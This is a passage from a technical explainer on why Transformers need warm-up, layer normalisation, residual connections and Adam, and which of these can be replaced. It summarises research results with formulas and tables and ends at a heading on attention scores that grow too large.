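$$\frac{a}{2}\,\text{Var}(x) = \frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta a)} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{4}.$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes about nine-tenths of the extra loss but slows training. With $a = s = 1$ and a rate of 0.1, the average distance to the minimum shrinks a thousandfold in 66 steps, and the extra loss settles at 0.026. A rate of 0.01 lowers the extra loss to 0.0025 but needs 687 steps to cover the same distance. Starting at 0.1 and later switching to 0.01 gives fast early progress and still reaches the lower loss. Real networks also have directions with very little curvature, where progress takes many steps even at a high rate.

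### The 2017 schedule

Vaswani and colleagues, who invented the Transformer, gave their schedule as one formula in *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\text{lr} = d^{-0.5} \cdot \min\left(\text{step}^{-0.5},\ \text{step} \cdot 4000^{-1.5}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector that the model holds for each position. The second term in the brackets is smaller for the first 4,000 steps, so the rate rises in a straight line. After that, it falls with the square root of the step number. The base model had $d = 512$ and trained for 100,000 steps:

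| Step | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00017 |
| 4,000 | 0.00070 |
| 16,000 | 0.00035 |
| 100,000 | 0.00014 |

The peak is $(512 \times 4000)^{-0.5}$, or about 0.0007. A shorter warm-up also raises the peak in this formula. With 1,000 warm-up steps, it would be 0.0014.

Warm-up predates the Transformer. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024), it may have been first used in modern deep learning in the 2015 ResNet paper, which kept the rate low for the first few epochs. Goyal and colleagues introduced the straight-line version in 2017 for training image networks with very large batches. But most convolutional and recurrent networks could start at a fairly high rate and only lower it. Warm-up therefore compensated for a weakness that most competing networks didn't have, so it can't explain why the Transformer outperformed them.

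### Adam's early averages

One suspect was the optimiser. Vaswani and colleagues used Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ for the gradient $g$ and $v$ for its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2, \qquad \Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}$$

The terms $1-\beta^t$ correct for the averages starting at zero, and the tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so every weight moves by the full learning rate, whether its gradient is 1 or 0.00001.

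Liu, Jiang and colleagues argued in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (2019) that $v$ is unreliable early in training because it averages few gradients. If the gradients have a bell-shaped distribution around zero, the multiplier $1/\sqrt{v}$ has infinite variance at the first step. On a small German–English translation dataset, their Transformer's training loss stayed at about 10 without warm-up and fell below 3 with it.

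They then tried to fix the multiplier without warm-up. In one test, they froze the weights for 2,000 steps while Adam collected gradients for $v$, and training then worked. In another, they raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, which limits the multiplier. This also prevented the failure, but the model ended up much worse than with warm-up. Their own optimiser, RAdam, has a built-in warm-up because it multiplies each step by a factor that grows as $v$ becomes more reliable. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this factor is about 0.22 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 1,000.

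However, the step does not have infinite variance even though the multiplier does, because a tiny first gradient gets a huge multiplier and the two cancel. The theory also covers any network trained with Adam, but most of these networks do not need warm-up. In GPT-2 tests reported in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024), a version of RAdam did better than ordinary Adam without warm-up, but not as well as Adam with a long warm-up. The paper also reports that plain gradient descent and the optimiser Lion can need warm-up, though neither uses $v$.

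### Where the normalisation sits

Another suspect was the position of layer normalisation. The 2017 design, now called Post-LN, normalises after each residual addition. Pre-LN instead normalises the input to each branch and leaves the main path alone, with one more normalisation at the very end:

$$\text{Post-LN: } x_{l+1} = \text{LN}\left(x_l + F(x_l)\right), \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } x_{l+1} = x_l + F\left(\text{LN}(x_l)\right)$$

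Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, calculated the gradients at the start of training. In the backward pass, layer normalisation multiplies the gradient by roughly $\sqrt d/\lVert x\rVert$, where $x$ is its input. In Post-LN this input has about the same length at every depth. In Pre-LN the main path grows with each addition, so the final normalisation shrinks the gradient. For a network with $L$ layers, the gradient of the last feed-forward weights is at most of order

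$$\text{Post-LN: } d\sqrt{\ln d}, \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}.$$

Measurements were consistent with these upper limits, which alone don't prove that the Post-LN gradient is large. As the network grew from 6 to 14 layers, the gradient's length stayed at about 1.6 in Post-LN and fell in Pre-LN. In Post-LN, it was also much larger near the output than in the lower layers. Xiong and colleagues concluded that a high initial learning rate makes the updates to the layers near the output destructive.

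They trained both designs on the same German–English dataset:

| Design | Optimiser | Warm-up steps | Peak rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Adam | None | 0.0005 or 0.001 | At most 8.45 |
| Post-LN | Adam | 500 | 0.0005 | 31.16 |
| Post-LN | Adam | 500 | 0.001 | 2.77 |
| Post-LN | Adam | 4,000 | 0.0005 or 0.001 | About 34 |
| Post-LN | Plain gradient descent | None | 0.001 or 0.005 | Just above 0 |
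| Pre-LN | Adam | None | 0.0005 | About 34 |

The failure with plain gradient descent is evidence that Adam is not the only cause. RAdam did train Post-LN Transformers without warm-up, but it made little difference with Pre-LN.

Pre-LN also trained faster, matching Post-LN's 15-epoch performance in 9 epochs. On BERT, it reached the same loss about 40% faster, but with a learning rate three times as high. Post-LN diverged at that rate, so some of the speed-up comes from the higher learning rate.

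### Small changes that add up

Five of RAdam's seven authors reached a different conclusion a year later. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether uneven gradients cause the failure. In a translation Transformer, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They found that gradients vanish only in Post-LN decoders, so they combined a Post-LN encoder with a Pre-LN decoder, 18 layers each. This removed the vanishing gradients, but training still diverged. It converged only when both halves were Pre-LN. They also found that Adam evens out most of the differences, giving weights with very different gradients updates of similar relative size.

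The hybrid result also counts against Xiong and colleagues' explanation, at least in its simplest form, because the layers near the hybrid's output were Pre-LN, and the theory predicts small gradients there.

Liu and colleagues blamed amplification instead. Suppose every branch starts with an output variance of 1. In Post-LN, normalisation resets the main path to 1 each time, so the newest branch always supplies half of the variance. In Pre-LN, the $i$-th branch supplies only about $1/i$, as in De and Smith's normalised ResNets. If all weights change slightly, the change in the network's output is proportional to the sum of these shares:

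$$\text{Post-LN: } \frac{N}{2}, \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N \approx \ln N$$

An 18-layer encoder has 36 branches, so the predicted change is 18 for Post-LN and about 4.2 for Pre-LN. When random noise was added to the weights, the measured changes followed these patterns closely ($R^2 = 0.99$). The fit was weaker for actual Adam updates ($R^2 = 0.75$), because these are not random.

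Their remedy, Admin, keeps Post-LN but multiplies the main path by a learned scale. The initial scale gives each new branch a share of about $1/i$, as in Pre-LN, and training can then increase it. These are the BLEU scores for English–German translation:

| Layers in encoder and decoder | Post-LN | Pre-LN | Admin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27.80 | 27.27 | 27.90 |
| 12 | Failed | 28.26 | 28.58 |
| 18 | Failed | 28.38 | 29.03 |

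Models using Admin train even though gradients still vanish in their decoders, which supports the amplification account. Without Admin, the 18-layer Post-LN model failed to train with 8,000 warm-up steps, and lengthening the warm-up to 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 steps did not help.

*Improving Transformer Optimization Through Better Initialization* (Huang, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) described a feedback loop between Adam and normalisation. Without warm-up, Adam's first updates are about ten times as large, and the inputs to layer normalisation in the decoder grow two- to threefold. Since normalisation divides the gradient by the length of its input, the gradient at the bottom of the network vanishes within a few steps, which makes Adam's average $v$ even less reliable. In the paper's tests without warm-up, plain gradient descent got stuck at first but recovered, while Adam never did. Xiong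 and colleagues saw no such recovery with plain gradient descent in 15 epochs.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to because they describe different points in training. Xiong and colleagues measured gradients before the first step, while Huang and colleagues measured them after the first few steps had disrupted training. Amplification may explain why those steps were so disruptive in a deep Post-LN network, and it also fits the observation that Transformers with three layers or fewer can train without warm-up.

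### The price of Pre-LN

Pre-LN became the standard for large language models because it trains reliably, but it can produce a worse model. Liu and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings on the small German–English dataset. Pre-LN converged in all of them, while Post-LN diverged in seven. In the eight where both converged, Post-LN beat Pre-LN seven times.

The likely reason is that each branch's share of the main path shrinks higher in the network, which is also what makes Pre-LN stable. The upper branches change the main path so little that neighbouring layers receive almost the same input. Adding another layer is then more like widening an existing one than deepening the network.

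Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpanNorm*, tried to get the stability of Pre-LN without this loss of depth. Their block normalises after each addition, as in Post-LN, but the second addition goes back to the block's original input:

$$y = \text{LN}\left(x + \text{Attention}(x)\right), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \text{LN}\left(x + \text{FFN}(y)\right)$$

With 5 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training data, ordinary Post-LN failed to train even with smaller initial weights in its branches. Pre-LN averaged 64.1% on a set of language benchmarks, and SpanNorm averaged 66.6%. Pre-LN is therefore not the best possible design at that size, though unused depth may not be the only reason it scored lower.

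The values on Pre-LN's main path can also grow too large. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* gives an upper limit for this growth, which is exponential in depth even with weight decay. Peri-LN, which normalises each branch's output as well as its input, limits the growth to linear. Google's Gemma 2 and 3 and the open model OLMo 2 use Peri-LN.

### Curvature and the edge of stability

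Most developers kept warm-up when they switched from Post-LN to Pre-LN, which suggests that Post-LN was not the only reason for it. A more general explanation starts from sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. For a fixed learning rate $\eta$, the stability limit is a sharpness of $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a rate of 0.01.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches the limit of $2/\eta$. It then hovers around that value while the loss jumps up and down but falls in the long run, although one would expect training to diverge or stall. This regime is called the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate made the sharpness immediately start rising towards the new, higher limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability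 Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, reproduced the behaviour in a simple function and explained why training there ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$.

A model by Damian and colleagues shows why training does not blow up. Let $x$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $\lambda$ the sharpness:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda_t)\,x_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \beta x_t^2)$$

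Here $\alpha$ is the natural drift of the sharpness and $\beta$ is a positive constant. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.1, so the swings grow by 10% per step and the loss rises. Once $\beta x^2$ exceeds $\alpha$, the sharpness starts to fall. When it drops below 200, the swings shrink.

During warm-up, the learning rate $\eta$ rises gradually, so the limit $2/\eta$ on the sharpness falls gradually. When the limit falls below the sharpness, training overshoots slightly, which reduces the sharpness. If training starts at the full rate, the sharpness may be so far above the limit that the first overshoot ruins the run.

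Kalra and Barkeshli varied the peak learning rate and the length of warm-up separately in fully connected networks, ResNets and Transformers, and found that the final result depended mainly on the peak rate. Longer warm-up helped mostly by letting networks train at higher peak rates without diverging. In networks that started in a flat region of the loss surface, it often didn't improve the best result, but it widened the range of rates that worked, which makes tuning easier.

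Standard Transformers start in a flat region but still need warm-up, because Adam rescales each direction by $1/\sqrt v$ and stability depends on the sharpness after this rescaling. Some of the first gradients are close to zero, so the rescaled sharpness starts out very high even where the ordinary sharpness is low. In one fully connected network with a peak rate of 0.001, it started at about a million, while the limit at that rate was about 38,000. Adam also recovers slowly from an early overshoot, because the spike in the gradient stays in $v$ for a long time and makes the following steps tiny.

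This happened even when Kalra and Barkeshli computed gradients from the whole dataset, so too few samples can't be the main cause. They also started $v$ at the square of the first gradient instead of zero, which works like a built-in warm-up and did at least as well as RAdam. Random starting values of the same overall size helped too, which suggests that the size of $v$ matters more than its accuracy. The earlier experiment with 2,000 frozen steps fits this explanation equally well, because an average over 2,000 gradients is rarely close to zero. However, Kalra and Barkeshli's models were all fairly small.

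Two theoretical papers from 2025 start from the loss instead. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, assume that the curvature is limited by how far the loss $f$ is above its minimum $f^*$:

$$\text{curvature} \le L_0 + L_1\,(f - f^*)$$

The safe rate is then about $1/(L_0 + L_1(f-f^*))$, which rises as the loss falls. If both constants are 1 and the gap $f-f^*$ shrinks from 9 to 1, the safe rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Alimisis and colleagues proved that such a schedule converges faster than a fixed rate. In experiments on language and vision models, their schedule, which has only one setting to choose, matched a tuned linear warm-up. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) proves a similar speed-up under a related assumption, including for gradients estimated from batches. The reason for lowering the rate later has to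 come from gradient noise, since under the curvature condition the safe rate keeps rising as the loss falls.

### Long constant phases and the final decay

After warm-up, developers of many language models have lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. They have to fix the length of the run in advance, because the curve depends on it. A schedule with a long constant phase avoids this, since developers can extend the phase and start the decay at any point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this pattern of warm-up, constant phase and decay the emerging standard for pre-training.

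DeepSeek (2026) raised and later lowered the learning rate when training DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, on 32 trillion tokens. The rate rose to 0.00027 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of the run and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. Even if every batch had contained the maximum of 75.5 million tokens, the run would have taken more than 420,000 steps. Warm-up was therefore less than 0.5% of training, compared with 4% for the base Transformer of 2017.

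How far the rate should fall is less settled. In the one-weight example, a final rate of one tenth of the peak leaves about a tenth of the extra loss from noise. A final rate of zero would in principle leave none, but the last steps would hardly move the weights. Bergsma and colleagues reported in 2025 that a straight-line decay to zero gave their language models a lower loss than a decay to a tenth, when the peak rate was well chosen and the models trained on enough data.

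## Which of these methods can a Transformer do without?

Moving the normalisation layers let a small Transformer train without warm-up, so other methods may be replaceable too. Researchers have tested this by removing residual connections, normalisation or Adam, sometimes adding a substitute. If training fails without a method but works with a substitute, the network needs something that does the same job, but not that particular method.

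### Translation models without residual connections

Bapna, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deeper Neural Machine Translation Models with Transparent Attention*, removed the residual connections from the encoders of two translation models. One was a Transformer and the other was RNMT+, a recurrent model built from LSTMs. These are the BLEU scores with six encoder layers:

| Model | English–German, with | English–German, without | Czech–English, with | Czech–English, without |
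|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 27.26 | Failed | 27.20 | 25.83 |
| RNMT+ | 26.63 | 26.37 | 25.77 | 25.43 |

Without residual connections, the recurrent model, RNMT+, lost about 0.3 points on each task, while the Transformer lost 1.4 points on one and failed on the other. On Czech–English, the Transformer's lead over RNMT+ shrank from 1.43 points to 0.40. Residual connections therefore helped the Transformer more, which could explain part of its advantage. But the comparison covers only one pair of small models, and Bapna and colleagues report no separate tuning for the versions without residual connections.

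With 12 or more encoder layers, RNMT+ trained well with residual connections and failed without them. The Transformer failed at these depths even with residual connections, so the deeper runs don't show what they contributed to it. Bapna and colleagues trained Transformer encoders with up to 20 layers by giving the decoder a learned mixture of all the encoder layers' outputs instead of only the top layer's. This gives the gradient a short route to the lower layers. They tested this only in networks that already had residual connections, not as a replacement for them.

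### Why attention makes all positions alike

Attention has a weakness that does not come from the gradient. For each position, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the position's vector by a weight matrix. One position's score for another is the product of its own query and the other's key. If the rows of $X$ are the vectors for all positions, then

$$\text{Attention}(X) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) X W_V$$

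Here $d_k$ is the length of a query, and the softmax is the step that turns each row of scores into proportions.

Averaging makes vectors more alike. Suppose two positions hold the values 0 and 1, and each places 60% of its attention on itself and 40% on the other. Their new values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Without residual connections, the next layer receives only these new values and averages them again.

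Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that this happens extremely fast in a network that consists only of attention layers. Let $r_L$ measure how far the vectors are from being identical after $L$ layers. Then

$$r_L \le c^{\,(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weights, the length of the queries and the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer). With $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, $7 \times 10^{-9}$ after three and $4 \times 10^{-25}$ after four. A quantity that merely halved with each layer would still be at 0.03. This failure is known as rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has a rank of at most 1.

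Each layer cubes the difference because attention uses its input both to compute the proportions and to supply the values they mix. If every position used the same proportions, all the outputs would be identical after one layer. The proportions vary between positions only through the product of a difference in queries and a difference in keys, so their variation is of order $r^2$. They are applied to values that themselves differ by about $r$, so the outputs differ by an amount of order $r^3$.

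The formula guarantees collapse only if the weights or the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed collapse far more widely. Feed-forward layers slow it down. Layer normalisation doesn't prevent it, since two vectors that point the same way still point the same way after rescaling. Residual connections can prevent it because they let the original vectors bypass every attention layer. For networks with residual connections, the paper proves only that infinitely many choices of weights avoid collapse, which doesn't show that a typical network avoids it.

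When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT and two similar models, the representations at different positions quickly became alike. They tested both untrained and trained models, but did not retrain any without the connections, so the feed-forward layers in the trained models received inputs unlike any they had been trained on.

A smaller experiment showed that the collapse can occur even when a layer has trained well. Dong and colleagues trained a single attention layer, without a residual connection, to move two points one step along two circular arcs, and it learned to do so almost perfectly. But when they fed its output back in repeatedly, which is equivalent to stacking many copies of the layer, the two points drifted together instead of following their arcs. The drift was slower with longer vectors and barely visible at a length of 128. Adding a residual connection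 or a feed-forward layer stopped or drastically slowed the drift.

Residual connections protect the forward signal in a Transformer as well as the gradient. Without them, a stack of attention layers can lose the differences between words during the forward pass.

### How the collapse stops learning

Once all positions hold the same vector, attention's output is the same whatever the proportions are. Changing the queries or keys then has no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, proved this and calculated what happens before the collapse is complete. They assumed that an untrained model spreads its attention evenly over all $n$ positions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between positions and $s$ is the typical size of the numbers in $X$, the squared length of the gradient is proportional to

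$$\text{queries and keys: } s^6\,(1-\rho)^2, \qquad \text{values: } s^2\left(1+\rho\,(n-1)\right)$$

With 100 positions, increasing $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 cuts the query gradient to a tenth of its length and makes the value gradient about 9.5 times as long. The model can then still learn what information to pass between positions, but it hardly learns which positions to attend to.

Noci and colleagues also found that ordinary residual connections only delay the problem. Their formulas, which leave out normalisation and treat the feed-forward layers as linear, give the following correlations for 100 positions that start out unrelated:

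| Branches | After 6 blocks | After 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Multiplied by $1/\sqrt L$ | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Here $L$ is the number of blocks in the whole network. With the smaller branches, the correlation stays below 0.02 however deep the network is. In their measurements, Pre-LN also slowed the rise in correlation without any explicit scaling, probably because each new branch adds proportionally less to the main path.

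*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that dropout also prevents the collapse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) identifies text length as a further cause. Longer texts make positions more alike even within one attention layer, which speeds up the collapse over depth.

### Transformers without residual connections

If residual connections are needed mainly because attention makes the representations of different positions more alike, a different form of attention might make them unnecessary. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) modified self-attention for this purpose. According to *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025), the resulting models trained with neither residual connections nor normalisation, but they needed about five times as many steps to match standard Transformers, or about five times the computation if each step takes the same amount.

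*Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which Ji and colleagues trained vision Transformers, which process images, stably without residual connections by changing only how they chose the initial weights. The paper also shows that a feed-forward layer without a residual connection generally can't compute exactly the same function as a layer of the same width with one. A network that trains well without residual connections has therefore learned a different solution.

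*Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) replaces the softmax proportions with an orthogonal matrix, which mixes positions without making them more alike. This doesn't work for ordinary language models, where a position may only draw on earlier ones, because an orthogonal matrix with that restriction can't mix positions at all.

The residual connections around attention matter more than those around the feed-forward layers. In vision Transformers, training fails without the attention connections, while removing the feed-forward ones does only modest damage. This is expected from rank collapse, because feed-forward layers process each position separately rather than averaging across positions.

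### Replacing normalisation with a careful start

De and Smith trained very deep ResNets without normalisation by starting every branch at zero. Several methods apply similar ideas to Transformers. Fixup (2019), designed for residual networks in general, sets the last weights in each branch to zero and shrinks the others according to depth. Huang and colleagues drew on their analysis of Adam's early steps to adapt Fixup to Transformers. Their version, T-Fixup, needs neither layer normalisation nor warm-up.

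Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, used a single learned number $\alpha_i$ for each branch:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha_i F(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = 0 \text{ at the start}$$

Each $\alpha_i$ starts at zero, so the network initially copies its input and the gradient reaches every depth unchanged. In a toy network where each branch multiplies a single number by 1, the output after 120 layers is $(1+\alpha)^{120}$ times the input, which is about $10^{36}$ for $\alpha = 1$ and exactly 1 for $\alpha = 0$. The weights inside the branches get no gradient in the first step because their gradient is multiplied by $\alpha_i$. However, $\alpha_i$ itself does get a gradient, and once it has moved away from zero, the rest of the branch starts to learn.

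Bachlechner and colleagues trained Transformers with 120 layers this way, without layer normalisation or warm-up. A 12-layer version reached a target loss on Wikipedia text 56% faster than a standard Transformer.

How well these methods compare with layer normalisation depends on the task. On the small German–English dataset, Noci and colleagues measured BLEU scores of 35.59 for T-Fixup and 34.55 for ReZero, against 35.39 for Post-LN. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger gap for vision Transformers trained on ImageNet. The base-size model reached 82.3% accuracy with layer normalisation, 77.2% with Fixup and 74.1% with SkipInit, De and Smith's method, which is very similar to ReZero. Both methods needed much lower learning rates to avoid diverging. Careful initialisation made these networks trainable, but nothing limited their signals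 once the weights had changed.

### Dynamic Tanh and Derf

Zhu and colleagues looked for a simpler operation that would keep limiting signals throughout training. They plotted the outputs of layer normalisation against its inputs in trained Transformers. The points for each position form a straight line, which is flatter when the position's values are more spread out, because normalisation divides them by a larger number. In the deeper layers, the points from all positions together often form an S-shaped curve that looks like tanh. About 99% of the values lie in the curve's nearly straight middle, and normalisation squashes the few extreme ones.

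They therefore replaced each normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Dynamic Tanh applies $\gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$ to each number $x$ separately, without computing a mean or variance. The network learns $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, an input of 0.2 becomes 0.10 and an input of 50 becomes 1.00, so a 250-fold difference shrinks to a tenfold one.

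Vision Transformers diverged partway through training when the tanh was removed, and accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.1% without the learned $\alpha$. During training, $\alpha$ closely followed the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so DyT learns one approximate rescaling for all positions, whereas normalisation calculates one for each position.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better curve and settled on Derf, which uses the error function, another S-shaped curve, and a learned shift $s$:

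$$\text{Derf}(x) = \gamma\,\text{erf}(\alpha x + s) + \beta$$

The table combines results from the two papers:

| Model and measure | Normalisation | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vision Transformer, accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| Large vision Transformer, accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| Largest image generator, FID (lower is better) | 19.9 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| Large speech model, loss | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
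| Caduceus, a DNA model, accuracy | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters, loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | – |
| LLaMA, 70 billion parameters, loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | – |

The LLaMA models, built to Meta's design and trained on 200 billion tokens, are the strongest evidence that a large language model can do without normalisation. But DyT was not quite a drop-in replacement, because Zhu and colleagues had to add a learned multiplier after the first layer and tune the starting value of $\alpha$ for each model size. At 7 billion parameters, the best values were 0.8 in attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere, and at 70 billion they were 0.2 and 0.05. DyT also did not replace batch normalisation well in classic ResNets.

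In the GPT-2 comparison, DyT did slightly worse than layer normalisation even with a tuned $\alpha$, so the two may not perform equally well in language modelling at every size. The two papers also share two authors, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

Chen and colleagues tested which features of the curve matter. A straight line made a vision Transformer diverge, but the same line cut off at −1 and 1 gave an accuracy of 82.2%, almost the same as layer normalisation. The model also trained with a curve that grows like $\ln(x^2+1)$, reaching 82.1%, but training failed with one that grows like $x^{2/3}$. The output therefore doesn't need a strict limit, and it is apparently enough for it to grow very slowly when the input is large.

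Networks with DyT or Derf fitted their training data less well than normalised ones, even where they did better on new data. For the base vision Transformer, the final training loss was 0.262 with layer normalisation and 0.268 with Derf. Chen and colleagues suggest that Derf does better because it overfits less, since its few learned parameters do not change with the input. If so, language models that see most of their training text only once should gain little, which is consistent with the tie on GPT-2.

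### What happens with no replacement at all

In *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026) removed every layer normalisation from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, without replacing them. They kept warm-up and clipped the gradient at 1.0. All five runs diverged, the earliest within 1,250 steps. Five runs with Pre-LN completed all 20,000 steps.

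When Gu and colleagues replayed one of the failures, the largest attention score grew from 40,000 to 6.2 billion in about 30 steps. The values on the main path stayed far below the largest number the computer could represent, so the failure began in attention. A score is the product of a query and a key, and both grow with the input, so doubling the input quadruples the score. Attention's Jacobian can also grow with the square of the input, which amplifies the gradient. Clipping limits the length of each update but not the scores, and it did not prevent these failures.

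Normalising only the input to the queries and keys, and not the main path or the values, was enough to make all five runs stable. These models had a higher validation loss than Pre-LN, at 3.21 to 3.23 compared with 3.03 to 3.06. Their attention scores also became large, yet training stayed stable, so Gu and colleagues attribute the divergence to how sharply the scores respond to changes in the input rather than to their size alone.

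Some small Transformers don't need normalisation. PatchTST, a forecasting model with at most 2.2 million parameters in these tests, trained without it in all 72 runs and was usually more accurate than with it. A 10-million-parameter version of another forecasting model, Toto 2.0, diverged in all five runs without normalisation. Its gated feed-forward layers multiply two signals together, so their output can quadruple when the input doubles. Normalising one of those signals prevented the divergence, while normalising the queries and keys only delayed it.

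### Can plain gradient descent replace Adam?

Transformers can learn without Adam, although researchers often cite them as networks that need it. Xiong and colleagues found that a Post-LN Transformer learned almost nothing with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the same learning rate for every weight. But Noci and colleagues trained the same design on the same German–English dataset with SGD and reached 31.36 BLEU, compared with 35.39 with Adam. The earlier failure may therefore have had as much to do with the training settings as with the optimiser.

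The formulas for the query and value gradients suggest where the remaining gap comes from. If the value gradient is many times larger than the query gradient, a learning rate that suits the values is far too low for the queries. Adam largely evens out such differences.

Noci and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch by changing the network instead. They removed layer normalisation and scaled the branches by $1/\sqrt L$, which raised the SGD score to 32.79. They then multiplied the attention scores by a constant before the softmax, which enlarges the gradients for the queries and keys. With this change, SGD reached 35.69 without warm-up, slightly better than Adam with either Post-LN or Pre-LN.

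This model had only six encoder and six decoder layers and was trained on a small dataset, and Noci and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. The experiment shows that Transformers don't inherently require Adam, but not that SGD would be practical for a large language model. Zhang and colleagues found rare extreme gradients when training BERT, and such gradients may cause trouble on larger and more varied data even if the average gradients are well matched.

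### What the substitutes have in common

| Component | Effect of removing it | Working substitute | Largest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections around attention | Positions become alike and training usually fails | Modified attention, at about five times the steps, or special initial weights | Deep research models, including vision Transformers |
| Residual connections around feed-forward layers | Modest loss of accuracy in vision Transformers | Often unnecessary | Vision Transformers |
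| Normalisation | GPT-2 diverges, but some small models train well | DyT | 70 billion parameters |
| Normalisation and warm-up together | Not tested without a substitute | Branches that start at zero (ReZero) | 120 layers |
| Adam | BLEU falls from 35.39 to 31.36 | SGD with scaled branches and attention scores | Six encoder and six decoder layers |

The successful substitutes stop large signals from growing out of control. In deep networks, they also keep each block close to copying its input at the start of training, or at least keep the positions distinct. Layer normalisation, a squashing curve and small branches can all help with this. A deep Transformer can do without any one of these methods if others provide both effects. Shallow networks have more leeway, as the original six-layer Post-LN design shows.

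Some of these methods are easier to replace than others, though. A 70-billion-parameter model without normalisation matched its normalised counterpart, so normalisation itself can't be essential to the success of Transformers. Removing residual connections has had far worse effects, and most of the other substitutes, including DyT, were tested in networks that still had them.

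## Do larger models need more stabilisation?

Larger models need more stabilisation because they become unstable at lower learning rates. Training runs for the largest language models have failed even with residual connections, normalisation, warm-up and gradient clipping all in place. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss that may fade within a few steps or ruin the run. Researchers have reproduced several of these failures in small models by raising the learning rate, so greater size seems mainly to worsen problems that small models can also have.

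### PaLM and OPT

Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters, had about 20 loss spikes despite gradient clipping, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team responded to each spike by restarting from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipping the data that had triggered the spike.

A batch can apparently set off a loss spike only when the model is already close to instability. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, point out that PaLM's spikes did not recur when the team trained on the same batches from different saved copies of the model. In their own small models, skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike.

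*OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months while Meta was training OPT-175B. Separately, the loss sometimes diverged, and the team responded by lowering the learning rate and resuming from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried replacing Adam with plain gradient descent mid-run, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

Spikes were still a problem in 2025. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a model with about 300 billion parameters. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, but wide ones can push benchmark scores close to chance. Whenever the developers detected a spike, they skipped the update and mixed the data back in later. This helped, but they found it difficult to eliminate spikes.

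### Attention scores that grow too large

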